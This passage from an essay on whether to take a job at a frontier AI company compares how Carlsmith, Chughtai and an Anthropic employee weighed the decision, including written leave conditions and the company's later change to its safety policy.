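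Carlsmith says his critics got him to think harder about the shares and to say openly that personal reasons counted. They did not change his decision to join or to take the shares. He had already left his old job when they responded, and the only people he mentions showing the post to beforehand are the communications staff of Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. He may well have consulted sceptical friends earlier, but the public debate came too late to be much of a test of whether to accept.

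### Chughtai's list

Chughtai collected his arguments before accepting a job on a frontier company's safety team. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, he gives seven reasons for joining such a team and ten against, and thanks the many people he spoke to. Several of the reasons also appear in 80,000 Hours' advice, including access to the strongest models and the danger that your views will shift without your noticing.

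One of his better arguments for joining is that a company is more likely to use research done inside it. Somebody there has to read an outsider's paper, think it good enough to change what they are doing, and then make the change. For research done inside, it is part of a manager's job to persuade the people who build the model, though he adds that managers can't always be relied on to do this. The difference matters more if very powerful AI is only a few years away, because outside ideas would have less time to spread.

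He also considers the argument that it might be good for your own company to become more powerful because it is more responsible than its rivals, but he warns that this can't be true of every company. A candidate with offers from two companies could check whether she believes this argument from both recruiters, since at least one of them must be wrong.

One reason he gives against joining is that far more people want to work on these safety teams than the companies can hire, so the next candidate may be nearly as good. 80,000 Hours thought companies were short of good people. Both could be right if the shortage is mainly among people who train models. In that case, turning down a capabilities job would set the company back more than turning down a safety job.

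He also points out that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the companies, which adopted them later. His example is Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against you. A new recruit will usually speed up somebody else's project, so a person with an unusual idea might do better elsewhere.

His evidence on employees' influence is mixed. The safety staff who left OpenAI in spring 2024 had failed to change its priorities. But employees' support is why Sam Altman is still its chief executive after the board dismissed him in 2023. Staff can have a great deal of power when most of them want the same thing, but that doesn't help a small group that disagrees.

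### The reasons he left in the background

The first commenter on the post said that Chughtai had covered the altruistic reasons well, but that people take these jobs mainly for money and status. The commenter still thought the jobs were reasonable on altruistic grounds alone. Chughtai replied that he had discussed money and status in a paragraph on career capital, the skills and reputation that help someone later, and that perhaps he should have separated them.

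He had mentioned high pay and prestige, but as resources for doing good later, since money lets you take risks and donate. A person can believe this sincerely and still be moved mostly by the salary. Ruth could check by imagining the salaries swapped, so that the nonprofit paid three times as much as the company. If she would then take the nonprofit job, pay is determining her choice. She may think that acceptable, but she should stop describing the choice as one about AI safety.

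Another reader complained that Chughtai had put two of the most serious objections too near the end and given them too little space. These were safetywashing (using safety work to make a company look more careful than it is) and the danger of building such powerful AI at all. The reader also noticed that he had not mentioned how joining might intensify the race between companies. Chughtai put all the reasons for joining first. If Hoch's finding about order applies to lists like this, that probably favoured joining, whether or not Chughtai intended it.

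### Compared with the full exercise

| Part of the exercise | Carlsmith | Chughtai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written plan and a probability that joining is better | A plan, but no probability | Neither |
| Assuming that the choice has failed | No | No |
| Comparison with the best alternative | Kept private | Left out, to make the list useful to more people |
| Critics consulted before the decision | Not described | Many people, with no names or account of who disagreed |
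| Critics answered after the decision | Yes, at length | Yes, briefly |
| Leave conditions | One fairly specific, without a date | None |
| A second probability | No | No |

Both men may have done more in private, and neither was trying to follow this procedure. Chughtai wrote a general guide for other people, so it would be unfair to expect it to include his personal conditions.

Still, neither writer assumed that the decision had already failed, and this probably affected what they wrote. Both describe what might go wrong, as in an ordinary risk review. Carlsmith writes that the company might become an echo chamber. If he had started from "it is November 2027 and Anthropic has distorted my views", he might have had to invent a specific occasion, such as softening a draft because a colleague he admired had worked on the thing he was criticising. He could then have asked a friend outside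 the company to check his drafts for that. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's results suggest that he would have produced more episodes of this kind, whether or not they were accurate.

### Leave conditions that met a real event

An Anthropic employee has done the part that Carlsmith and Chughtai mostly left out. In an online discussion he explained that he had written down personal commitments before he joined, and added others as new subjects came up. Some are fixed rules, and others depend on his judgement. He also committed himself not to count his pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. He gave a few examples of what would make him resign:

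- He comes to think that Anthropic does more harm than good.
- The company abolishes its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of its board, without a good replacement.
- It seriously or deliberately violates its responsible scaling policy, or misleads the public about it.
- He loses trust in the integrity of its leaders.

Two of these are specific enough for outsiders to test, and readers tried. One reader asked the employee what he would do if the trust still existed but exercised no real oversight, which the reader thought was already true. The employee disagreed, pointing out that the trust sees safety reports before the company releases a model. Whoever is right, a condition that mentions only abolition would not be met if the trust slowly became useless.

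The policy condition became hard to apply in 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to halt. A reader asked whether this counted as a violation. The company had changed the rules through its own procedure, so in one sense it had broken nothing. But the reader wondered what could ever count as a violation if the company could remove a commitment once it became too burdensome. The employee may have thought the new policy better than the old one, and a person should be able to conclude that without breaking a promise.

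Ruth's second leave condition has the same weakness, because it refers to the company's published safety policy, which the company can rewrite the week before a release. She could fix this by giving Joan a copy of the policy on the day she signs and changing the condition to "the company releases a model that this version would have required it to hold back". The condition still shouldn't oblige her to resign, because policies sometimes change for good reasons.

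### People who said no

Carlsmith and Chughtai both decided to join. Comparable essays by people who weighed the arguments and turned down an offer are much harder to find. Coxon and the other departing employees explained why they left, but they were describing what they had seen inside, and none had published a review of the decision before joining that could be compared with how it turned out.

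Few people publish their reasons for refusing a job at a frontier AI company, partly because they usually don't owe their friends an explanation, as someone does who joins a company she has called dangerous. People who refuse may also worry about embarrassing a company they might apply to again, or about seeming to boast about the offer. The shortage of published refusals therefore doesn't show that careful people usually accept, but a candidate who prepares by reading essays about the decision will mostly read good writers explaining why they said yes.

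She may have to ask in private to find someone who refused an offer. When Hubinger announced that he was leaving a research nonprofit for Anthropic, he invited anyone with an offer from the company to talk it through with him. He chose to join, so he probably finds the case for joining persuasive. But if people accepted his invitation, he may know some who refused, and she could ask him to introduce her to one.
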